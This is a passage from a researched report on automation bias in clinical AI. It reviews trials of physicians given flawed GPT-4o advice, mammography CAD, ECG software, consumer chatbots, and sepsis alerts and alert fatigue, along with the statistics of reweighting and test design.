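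Guo and colleagues reanalyzed published experiments and reached some different conclusions. Bansal and co-workers had given people law-school admission questions with AI advice and suspected that explanations led them to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Fogliato and co-workers, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it at once. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad.

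### A trial in which everyone had the AI

Ihsan Qazi and co-workers, who ran the Pakistani trial described above, later tested the effect of wrong advice. In their *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, and could also use conventional resources. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

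*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve–muscle connection. The planted advice instead suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and supported it with an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

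Judges who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. According to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each, their top diagnosis, and sensible next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap grew from 11.6 to 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians with error-free advice got the top diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

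Because both groups had the same cases and physicians were randomly assigned to receive advice with or without errors, the trial is good evidence that wrong advice led to worse answers than right advice did. The average over all six cases probably understates the effect on the three with errors. If the errors did not affect answers to the other three, and all six were equally hard, physicians given the wrong advice scored about 62% on those three cases, about 23 points below the other group. The NEJM Clinician summary reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

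But the trial can't show harm, because it had no group without AI. A registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, labels the group that received error-free advice "No Intervention", which a hurried reader could take to mean that the group had no AI. If these physicians would have scored 80% on their own, the flawed advisor lowered their average by about seven points. If they would have scored 65%, it raised their average by about eight points, although it still lowered their score on the flawed cases by about three. The two reported averages give no reason to favour either possibility.

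In the team's earlier trial, trained physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% with GPT-4o. If the unaided score in the later trial was anywhere near 43%, even physicians whose advice was wrong half the time did much better than they would have alone. The comparison is shaky, though, because the cases, the physicians or the advice must have differed between the trials. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, compared with 71.4% for physicians with GPT-4o in the earlier one. A 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and co-workers did measure the unaided baseline. Bihorac reports that the accuracy of the study's 457 US clinicians fell 11.3 points below that baseline when they saw systematically biased predictions.

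Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that the result of Qazi's trial resembles the effect of any inaccurate information. A physician who read "ALS" in a colleague's referral letter might have gone just as far wrong. The invented muscle test strengthens their point, since anyone who believed it was real had a reason to reconsider. It is also unclear whether the physicians trusted GPT-4o more than it deserved, since it had outscored physicians in the earlier trial. However, the case contained strong evidence against the planted diagnosis, and overlooking such evidence because a machine has given an answer fits the usual description of automation bias. Adding a group that received the same wrong text under a colleague's name would help settle whether the machine's involvement mattered. The answer affects what to call the loss and how to prevent it, but not how badly a wrong diagnosis affects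 the patient.

In the team's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The team describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, which comes closer to the definition of automation bias. But the trial doesn't settle the question, because the cues contained new information from three other language models. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that the physicians without cues had used what they knew badly. The trial also had no group working without AI, as before.

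### From the test's error rate to the real one

In many tests, including some with natural errors, half the advice is wrong, but few products are wrong that often. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports that the AI's list in the Japanese trial contained the correct diagnosis in eight of the 16 cases. An average from such a test is a poor guide to the AI's effect in a hospital where it is wrong one time in ten, but researchers can reweight the results to match the hospital's error rate if the test included people working without AI.

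Suppose that doctors are right 75% of the time without AI, 85% of the time with right advice and 60% of the time with wrong advice. If the share of wrong advice is *e*, then

accuracy with the advisor = 85% × (1 − *e*) + 60% × *e*

The advisor looks harmful when half its advice is wrong, with accuracy at 72.5%, but the same advisor looks very useful when a tenth is wrong, with accuracy at 82.5%. It has no net effect when 40% of its advice is wrong, because right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15.

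The result is only approximate, because people rely more on an advisor that is usually right. Doctors who rarely see the program fail may stop checking it, and their accuracy with wrong advice could drop from 60% to, say, 40%. With a tenth of the advice wrong, they would then be right 80.5% of the time instead of 82.5%, and the break-even point would fall from 40% to 22%. People who have caught several planted errors may also start to reject good advice, so a test with many errors could underestimate the 85% accuracy with correct advice. Researchers can measure how much the error rate affects the results by giving one group, for example, 10% wrong advice and another 30%.

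Reweighting also assumes that wrong advice is as likely on easy cases as on hard ones. If the program's real errors fall on scans that doctors usually misread anyway, wrong advice will spoil fewer right answers, and the calculation should use a separate baseline for those scans. The mix of diseases may also need reweighting. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, which tested a triage system from the company Babylon on simulated consultations, included many rare conditions and reweighted its results by how often each disease occurs in a year.

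### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a program is wrong on 2% of scans and a hospital wants to estimate *m* to within ten percentage points. If *m* is about 0.3, the hospital needs around 80 readings in which the doctor was right at first and the program was wrong. If the doctor is right at first on 80% of the scans with wrong advice, it takes about 100 readings with wrong advice to get those 80. At the program's natural error rate, the test would need about 5,000 readings in all. If the researchers make a quarter of the advice wrong, about 400 are enough.

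These figures are too low if the same doctors supply many of the readings, since a doctor who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. With 20 relevant readings per doctor and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of readings needed rises from 80 to more than 230. Recruiting more doctors is therefore usually better than giving each one more scans.

An overall loss can be even harder to detect. In the earlier example, a new scanner made the program less accurate, and the doctor's accuracy fell from 80% to 76.4%. A trial with separate groups needs about 2,060 independent readings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. Qazi's trial had at most 132 per group, which was enough to detect a large difference between good and bad advice but could easily miss a loss of a few percentage points.

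Adding participants also can't make up for a small number of distinct errors. Qazi's trial and the eardrum study each used three. If one of those errors were unusually persuasive, adding a thousand physicians would only make the estimate of its persuasiveness more precise. A test should include many different errors, even if each participant sees only a few.

The reweighting needs the program's real error rate, which the hospital can measure without using any doctors' time by running the program on old scans with known outcomes. This too takes many scans if errors are rare, because a program that makes no mistakes on 300 scans could still be wrong on as many as one in a hundred.

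## Anchoring on wrong advice in medical diagnosis

Anchoring on a wrong suggestion can change a diagnosis in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. Suppose the shadow on the doctor's scan is an old scar, but the screen shows "cancer". She may start from that hypothesis and check whether the shadow could be cancer instead of asking what it is. With a diagnosis already in front of her, she may not open the file that holds an older scan with the same shadow. She may also read an ambiguous sign differently, so that an edge she would have called slightly uneven now looks irregular, as the edge of a tumour often does.

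### Telling the routes apart

Most studies of AI advice record only the final diagnosis, so researchers can't tell how the advice influenced the doctor. To find out, they also have to track where doctors look, which records they open, how they describe what they see or which treatment they choose.

Eye movements give the most direct evidence of a narrowed search. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' gaze. When the AI wrongly cleared a mammogram that showed cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits a narrowed search, but the radiologists may have looked less because they had already accepted that the breast was normal.

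*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice even though they had opened information that showed it was wrong. Psychologists call this "looking but not seeing". These people had opened the information they needed, so the advice must have affected what they noticed or how they interpreted it. People who check more make fewer of these errors, but the study reports that prompts to verify the advice have had little success. That would make sense if many of the errors happen after the person has looked.

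In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 hospital residents a short case and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some residents also saw a computer's erroneous interpretation of the ECG. They report that this had no effect on how the residents themselves read the ECG, so a study of diagnoses alone would have missed its effect on treatment. Of the residents who saw the erroneous interpretation, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who thought the ECG showed a shortage of blood to the heart, the figures were 54% and 25%. Perhaps those who saw the computer's interpretation took it as a second opinion that agreed with their own, and so felt sure enough to act. The experiment used only one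 ECG, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

Of the routes by which wrong advice can influence a diagnosis, becoming the doctor's starting hypothesis is the hardest to isolate. A researcher would have to give all the doctors the same evidence and vary only whether they see the advice before or after forming a view. The larger studies of ECGs and mammograms did not do this, so they show how strongly wrong advice influences doctors but not by which route.

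### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

ECG machines have printed provisional diagnoses for decades, which makes them one of the oldest opaque advisors in medicine. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003), 30 residents read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. They interpreted 55.4% of findings correctly with it and 48.9% without it.

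When the computer was wrong, residents who saw its interpretation made the same mistake 67.7% of the time, compared with 34.6% for residents who had not seen it. About half of the errors that looked like deference to the computer would therefore have occurred anyway. Wrong interpretations lowered accuracy by about eight points, a drop that could have been due to chance, while correct ones raised it by 15.

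Some of these errors affect patients' treatment. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG software had diagnosed either irregular heart rhythm. The diagnosis was wrong for 89 of them. Doctors corrected it for 53 but not for the other 36, and 12 patients were given blood-thinning drugs they did not need.

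Doctors caught about 60% of the false alarms, and about one patient in eighty received the wrong treatment. The study can't show whether the software did net harm, because some doctors would have made the same mistake alone and others would have missed true cases that the software found. The study also relied on patient records, so it could count only the corrections that someone had written down.

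### Mammograms and the readers who lost most

In breast screening, radiologists and other trained readers examine mammograms and recall women for further tests if they may have cancer. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks regions that a reader might otherwise overlook. Hospitals adopted early versions assuming that extra marks could only help. According to the label of one widely used product, the R2 ImageChecker, using it as directed did not increase the potential for missed lesions.

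A British trial of that product found no significant change in readers' accuracy when they used CAD, and no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Fifty readers each examined 180 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without. The set contained 60 cancers, 20 of which had been missed at screening.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Using readings made without CAD, they scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it, and each reader's skill as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled. They then estimated how the effect of CAD varied with both scores.

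CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered that of the six most skilled readers on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40% to 26%. Across all readings, the first group recalled cancers about 32 more times with CAD, and the second group about 13 fewer times. A trial of the same product with harder cancers or better readers could have found a net loss.

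The CAD program correctly marked most of the easy cancers but only about a quarter of the difficult ones, so it was least likely to help with the cancers for which readers most needed it. A reader who was reassured by the absence of a mark would have missed the cancers that only a skilled person could find.

The 14.5-point figure warrants caution. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they drew the lines between easy and difficult cancers, and between more and less skilled readers, after seeing where CAD seemed to help or hinder. They also picked the six best readers partly by the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so some of the six may have had a good session without CAD and would have done worse in the other session anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that skill was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers a reader found, but this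 is weak reassurance because the result was close to significant (p = 0.08).

However, other studies support the general finding. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output* (2004) and a companion study, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose a set of cases with many cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly. Radiologists found significantly fewer of the cancers with CAD than without it.

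A more recent experiment tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They showed a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

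| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a manager who saw only those cases could not tell which radiologists would do well when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. Part of each group's difference in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions may therefore come from correct suggestions raising accuracy rather than wrong ones lowering it.

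Experience helped in this experiment, but in the British data the most skilled readers' performance fell the most. The results are compatible because years of practice are not the same as measured skill, and the errors were of different kinds. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a wrong rating, which an experienced person can recognise as odd. The British readers mostly had to notice a cancer that the program had not marked, and an unmarked area does not look odd. Skilled readers also had more room to get worse, since without CAD they found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others.

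### Deliberately biased advice

In a 2023 study by Jabbour and co-workers, clinicians read cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing predictions from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, while seeing biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models assigned a high chance of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction did not significantly reduce the loss in accuracy.

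With these figures, it takes about four cases of ordinary advice to make up for the harm from one case of biased advice, so an advisor that gave biased advice for more than about 20% of patients would do net harm. A bias against one group can be serious even below that limit, because that group bears all of the harm while the other patients get the benefit.

### Good advice that goes unused

Doctors also make errors by keeping a wrong answer when the AI has the right one. This failure attracts less attention, partly because it resembles caution, and it is unlikely to be recorded as an AI error. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 30%, the AI puts it at 90%, and the best estimate combining both would be 75%. The doctor takes the advice seriously but moves only to 45%. If she orders a biopsy only above 50%, the patient goes home with an untreated tumour.

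The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study behaved much like this. They gave the program too little weight and also counted shared evidence twice. The researchers concluded in the 2023 version of their paper that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The study is a useful corrective to the mammography experiments because the same person can trust a program too little in general and still make a particular mistake by following it.

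The shortfall was larger in Goh and colleagues' trial, where access to GPT-4 closed only two points of the 18-point gap between unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone. Some physicians may have seen the right diagnosis and rejected it. Others may never have seen it, because they had to decide for themselves what to ask, whereas the researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4's solo run. The final scores don't distinguish between these cases.

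Bean and colleagues could separate them because they kept the transcripts. In their experiment, members of the public read one of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

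When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full scenario, it named at least one relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversations with participants, it did so only 65.7% of the time. Participants' final answers contained a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, whichever chatbot they used.

The losses that occurred before the models gave advice came largely from what users typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down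 in a dark room.

The later losses show that participants chose poorly among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of them correct, so picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another took a better approach and held back some symptoms to check later whether the chatbot's diagnosis fitted them.

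These chatbots made people worse at naming conditions than ordinary aids did. The control group, which used ordinary aids, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of finding a relevant condition, though the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. The chatbots alone were far better at naming conditions than either group. Much of their good advice never reached the participants, and what did came mixed with wrong suggestions that participants couldn't tell apart from it. These problems, rather than a general distrust of machines, kept participants from using the good advice.

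The data date from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues also found that the usual ways of testing a model would not have revealed the problem. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people. A better score in such a simulation is therefore little evidence that people will receive and use the advice.

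### Where AI support improved care

Two large studies of routine care had more favourable results. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, with the AI's marks available to them.

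Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do with AI. Later results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups.

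The interval cancers help address a concern raised by the eye-tracking experiment. If radiologists had searched carelessly wherever the AI gave a low score, more women should have developed symptoms from cancers that the screening missed, but the trial found no such increase. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because of the AI, but if so, other improvements at least made up for it. The trial also compared two ways of organising screening, so it doesn't show how much the advice changed any one radiologist's judgment.

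The other study took place in 15 primary care clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that reviews a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who rated a sample of the records. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. OpenAI staff helped run the study, so an independent replication would be valuable.

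AI Consult avoids several of the problems in the earlier experiments. It gives feedback after the clinician has already written something down, so it has less influence on their initial hypothesis. It uses the clinical notes, so the clinician doesn't have to think of a question or type out the symptoms. It also interrupts mainly when its assessment differs from the clinician's. Any of these features might explain the better results, but the study did not vary them separately. The clinics also had more errors to correct than a typical experiment, which gave good advice more chances to help.

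### When the AI is far more accurate than the doctor

In most of the experiments with wrong advice, doctors and the AI were about equally accurate, or the researchers deliberately made the AI worse. On hard diagnostic problems, the best systems are now well ahead of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses before it gives a final answer. The test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations, in which the AI or physician decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

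Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches were right 36% of the time, and those without them 22%. On cases drawn from US emergency admissions, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

The table below uses the formula for repairs and spoiled answers to calculate the effect of such a gap. It assumes independent errors and a doctor with the same habits as in the earlier example (*r* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.3). The last row is an invented case of routine work, where the doctor is slightly better than the AI.

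| Kind of case | Doctor alone | AI alone | Lost by rejecting good advice | Lost by following bad advice | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 36% | 83% | 26.6 points | 1.8 points | 60.7% |
| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 21.2 points | 2.8 points | 65.4% |
| Earlier example | 80% | 85% | 8.5 points | 3.6 points | 84.9% |
| Routine cases | 98% | 95% | 1.0 point | 1.5 points | 97.5% |

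On the very hard cases, the doctor loses about 14 times as much accuracy by rejecting good advice as by following bad advice. Training that stopped her from ever following bad advice would raise her accuracy by less than two points, while training that got her to follow good advice 60% of the time instead of 50% would raise it by more than five. A warning that makes her more sceptical of all advice would probably lower her accuracy.

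This conclusion does not depend much on the assumption of independent errors. The AI is right in 83% of cases and the doctor in 36%, so however their errors overlap, the share of cases that only the AI gets right exceeds the share that only the doctor gets right by 47 percentage points. Even with the least favourable overlap, only the AI is right in 64% of cases and only the doctor in 17%. Advice would then lower the doctor's accuracy only if she accepted wrong advice nearly four times as readily as right advice.

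One weakness of the comparison with physicians, which Park relays from TechCrunch, is that the physicians were generalists, while in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle such cases. A specialist who was right 60% of the time would trail the AI by less, but would still lose about 17 points by rejecting good advice and about three by following bad advice. The AI and the physicians also worked separately, so their scores don't show what a physician would achieve with MAI-DxO as an advisor. Microsoft has started a clinical study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

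Wrong advice matters most when the doctor is already very accurate, as in the last row of the table. Most consultations are closer to this than to the hard cases published in medical journals, and the habits that help so much on hard cases make the doctor slightly worse on these routine ones. So an AI with an excellent record on difficult diagnoses can still do harm in a clinic that mostly sees colds and sprains, unless it is at least nearly as good as the doctors on those too.

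A doctor's own judgment also matters when the AI works from false or missing information. A simulated consultation returns a correct result for each test the AI orders, but a real file may contain another patient's blood test, and a real patient may leave out the most informative symptom. The doctor at the bedside can sometimes notice these problems when the AI may have no way to. In the Qazi trial, a physician who knew that nobody had performed the muscle test mentioned in the AI's advice had a sound reason to overrule it. Doctors need enough practice to spot such problems, so it would be a concern if working with AI eroded their skills, as it may have done among some endoscopists.

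Finally, a rare mistake can outweigh many correct answers if it does enough harm. The Swedish patients who took blood thinners for a rhythm disorder they did not have risked serious bleeding for no benefit. On a very hard case, a doctor might reasonably follow the AI in choosing the next blood test even if she doubts its diagnosis, because a needless blood test does little harm. Before operating or prescribing a toxic drug, she has good reason to confirm the diagnosis with a test that doesn't depend on the AI.

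## Overload and loss of situational awareness

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one piece of advice at a time and let them consider it. On a hospital ward, advice can arrive all day, on top of other work, and may take more attention than the staff have. This overload is typical of systems that raise many false alarms. An advisor can also do so much of the work that people stop following what is going on, which tends to happen when the system is nearly always right.

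### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. It flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition, but also 98 of the 980 who don't. Only 16 of its 114 alerts (14%) are correct, so the staff must handle about seven alerts for each real case found.

The table changes one of these figures at a time.

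| Version | Alerts per 1,000 patients | True alerts | Alerts per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 114 | 16 | 7.1 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 117 | 19 | 6.2 |
| Specificity of 95% | 65 | 16 | 4.1 |
| Condition in 0.5% of patients | 104 | 4 | 25.9 |

Better sensitivity barely reduces the number of alerts per case, because nearly all the alerts come from healthy patients. Halving the false alarm rate helps much more. The same program is far more burdensome on a ward where the condition is rarer.

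If each alert takes three minutes to check, 114 alerts take 5.7 hours, or about 21 minutes for each of the 16 cases found. But the staff would have found some of those cases anyway. If they would have found ten, the alerts add only six, at 57 minutes each. An hour is well spent if it catches a life-threatening infection, but it is an hour taken from other work. If nurses take the 5.7 hours from their rounds and miss more than six equally serious cases as a result, the alerts do net harm.

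There is little good evidence on how long people take to check advice. In colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a live video of the bowel, the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* puts the added inspection time at only about 9 to 34 seconds per patient. But doctors using the AI also removed 11–39% more growths that turned out to be harmless. Each removal carries a small risk and creates laboratory work, so measuring only inspection time would miss much of the added burden.

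### A sepsis alarm in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. To catch it early, hundreds of US hospitals use a proprietary model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company. The model gives each patient a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

The first version did poorly when outside researchers tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 38,455 hospital stays, reports an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and random guessing would give 0.5. Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, at the standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

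*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version was clearly better, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. For the first version, the range was 7–14%.

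These percentages count each visit once, but staff have to deal with every alert, so a hospital estimating their workload needs the figures per alert. A patient whose score is updated every 15 minutes can cross the threshold many times. When each prediction was counted separately, it took 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the same version. The area under the curve was 0.86 by hospital stay but 0.62 by prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but that most of the remaining ones would still be false.

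The score is also hard to interpret. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a nurse who moved between them could not assume that a score of 30 meant the same thing. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and the model can't score such patients reliably. Wong and colleagues excluded them, so the 60% caught at Michigan is only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

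None of this proves that the alarm does harm. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotic. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether these early alerts improved patients' outcomes. They identified sepsis partly from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt, so the model's measured accuracy may be somewhat too high.

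### What override rates reveal

Clinicians dismiss, or override, most of the alerts they get. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Most of these alerts came from simple rules rather than modern AI, but a clinician still has to decide whether to act on each one.

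Doctors can have good reason to override an alert, so these rates do not measure fatigue. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides to be appropriate. Common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 medication alerts were clinically relevant, although the researchers chose the drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts.

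More targeted alerts can have lower override rates. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports a rate of 59.6% for an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports 37% for a warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. In the published counts for that warning, doctors overrode it 60% of the time if the patient had a record of taking such drugs, but only 4% of the time otherwise. This difference suggests that doctors were reading the warning rather than dismissing every alert out of fatigue, though they may have been wrong to take past use as reassurance.

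Other overrides look much worse. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 warnings about drugs and doses that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. Frequent warnings may have worn these prescribers down, or prescribers who ignore warnings may keep prescribing the same way and so trigger more of them.

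*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for fatigue. Desensitisation means that an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A hospital can reduce overload by removing alerts, but might counter desensitisation by changing how an old alert looks.

Researchers analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19.4% of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance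 of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results favour overload as the explanation for low acceptance, and they suggest that the number of interruptions per patient matters more than how busy the clinician is.

If extra reminders cause the 30% drop in acceptance, adding one can reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians act on. Suppose a doctor gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate falls to 14%, and she accepts 0.56 per visit. But clinicians who receive more reminders may instead accept fewer because the standard advice fits their patients less well, and the researchers could adjust for this only roughly. Ancker and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence. One earlier review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. In another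 study, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation.

Sometimes people stop receiving alerts altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse and breathing, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. In some cases, alarms were deliberately off or unused because they had previously caused unsustainable fatigue among nurses. This protects nurses' attention but also removes the true alarms.

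### Following the advice but not the situation

An advisor that raises few false alarms can leave a person with too little to do, and she may then lose situational awareness. Researchers usually describe this awareness with a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels. At the first, perception, our doctor notices that a patient's pulse is rising and his blood pressure is falling. At the second, comprehension, she realises that together these suggest internal bleeding. At the third, projection, she expects him to go into shock within the hour unless someone treats him. Each level depends on the one before. If a screen only shows "high risk, call surgeon", she can do the right thing without reaching any of them, but she will be poorly prepared if the program is wrong or the patient's condition changes.

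Asking the doctor how well she understands the situation doesn't work well, because she can't report what she has failed to notice. Endsley therefore developed a simulator test. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers, such as what the blood pressure of the patient in bed four is, which patient is getting worse and who will need help next. The answers give a separate score for each level. One objection is that the test partly measures memory, and a doctor who knows where to find a blood pressure reading may not need to remember it. Other researchers leave the screens on and measure how quickly people answer.

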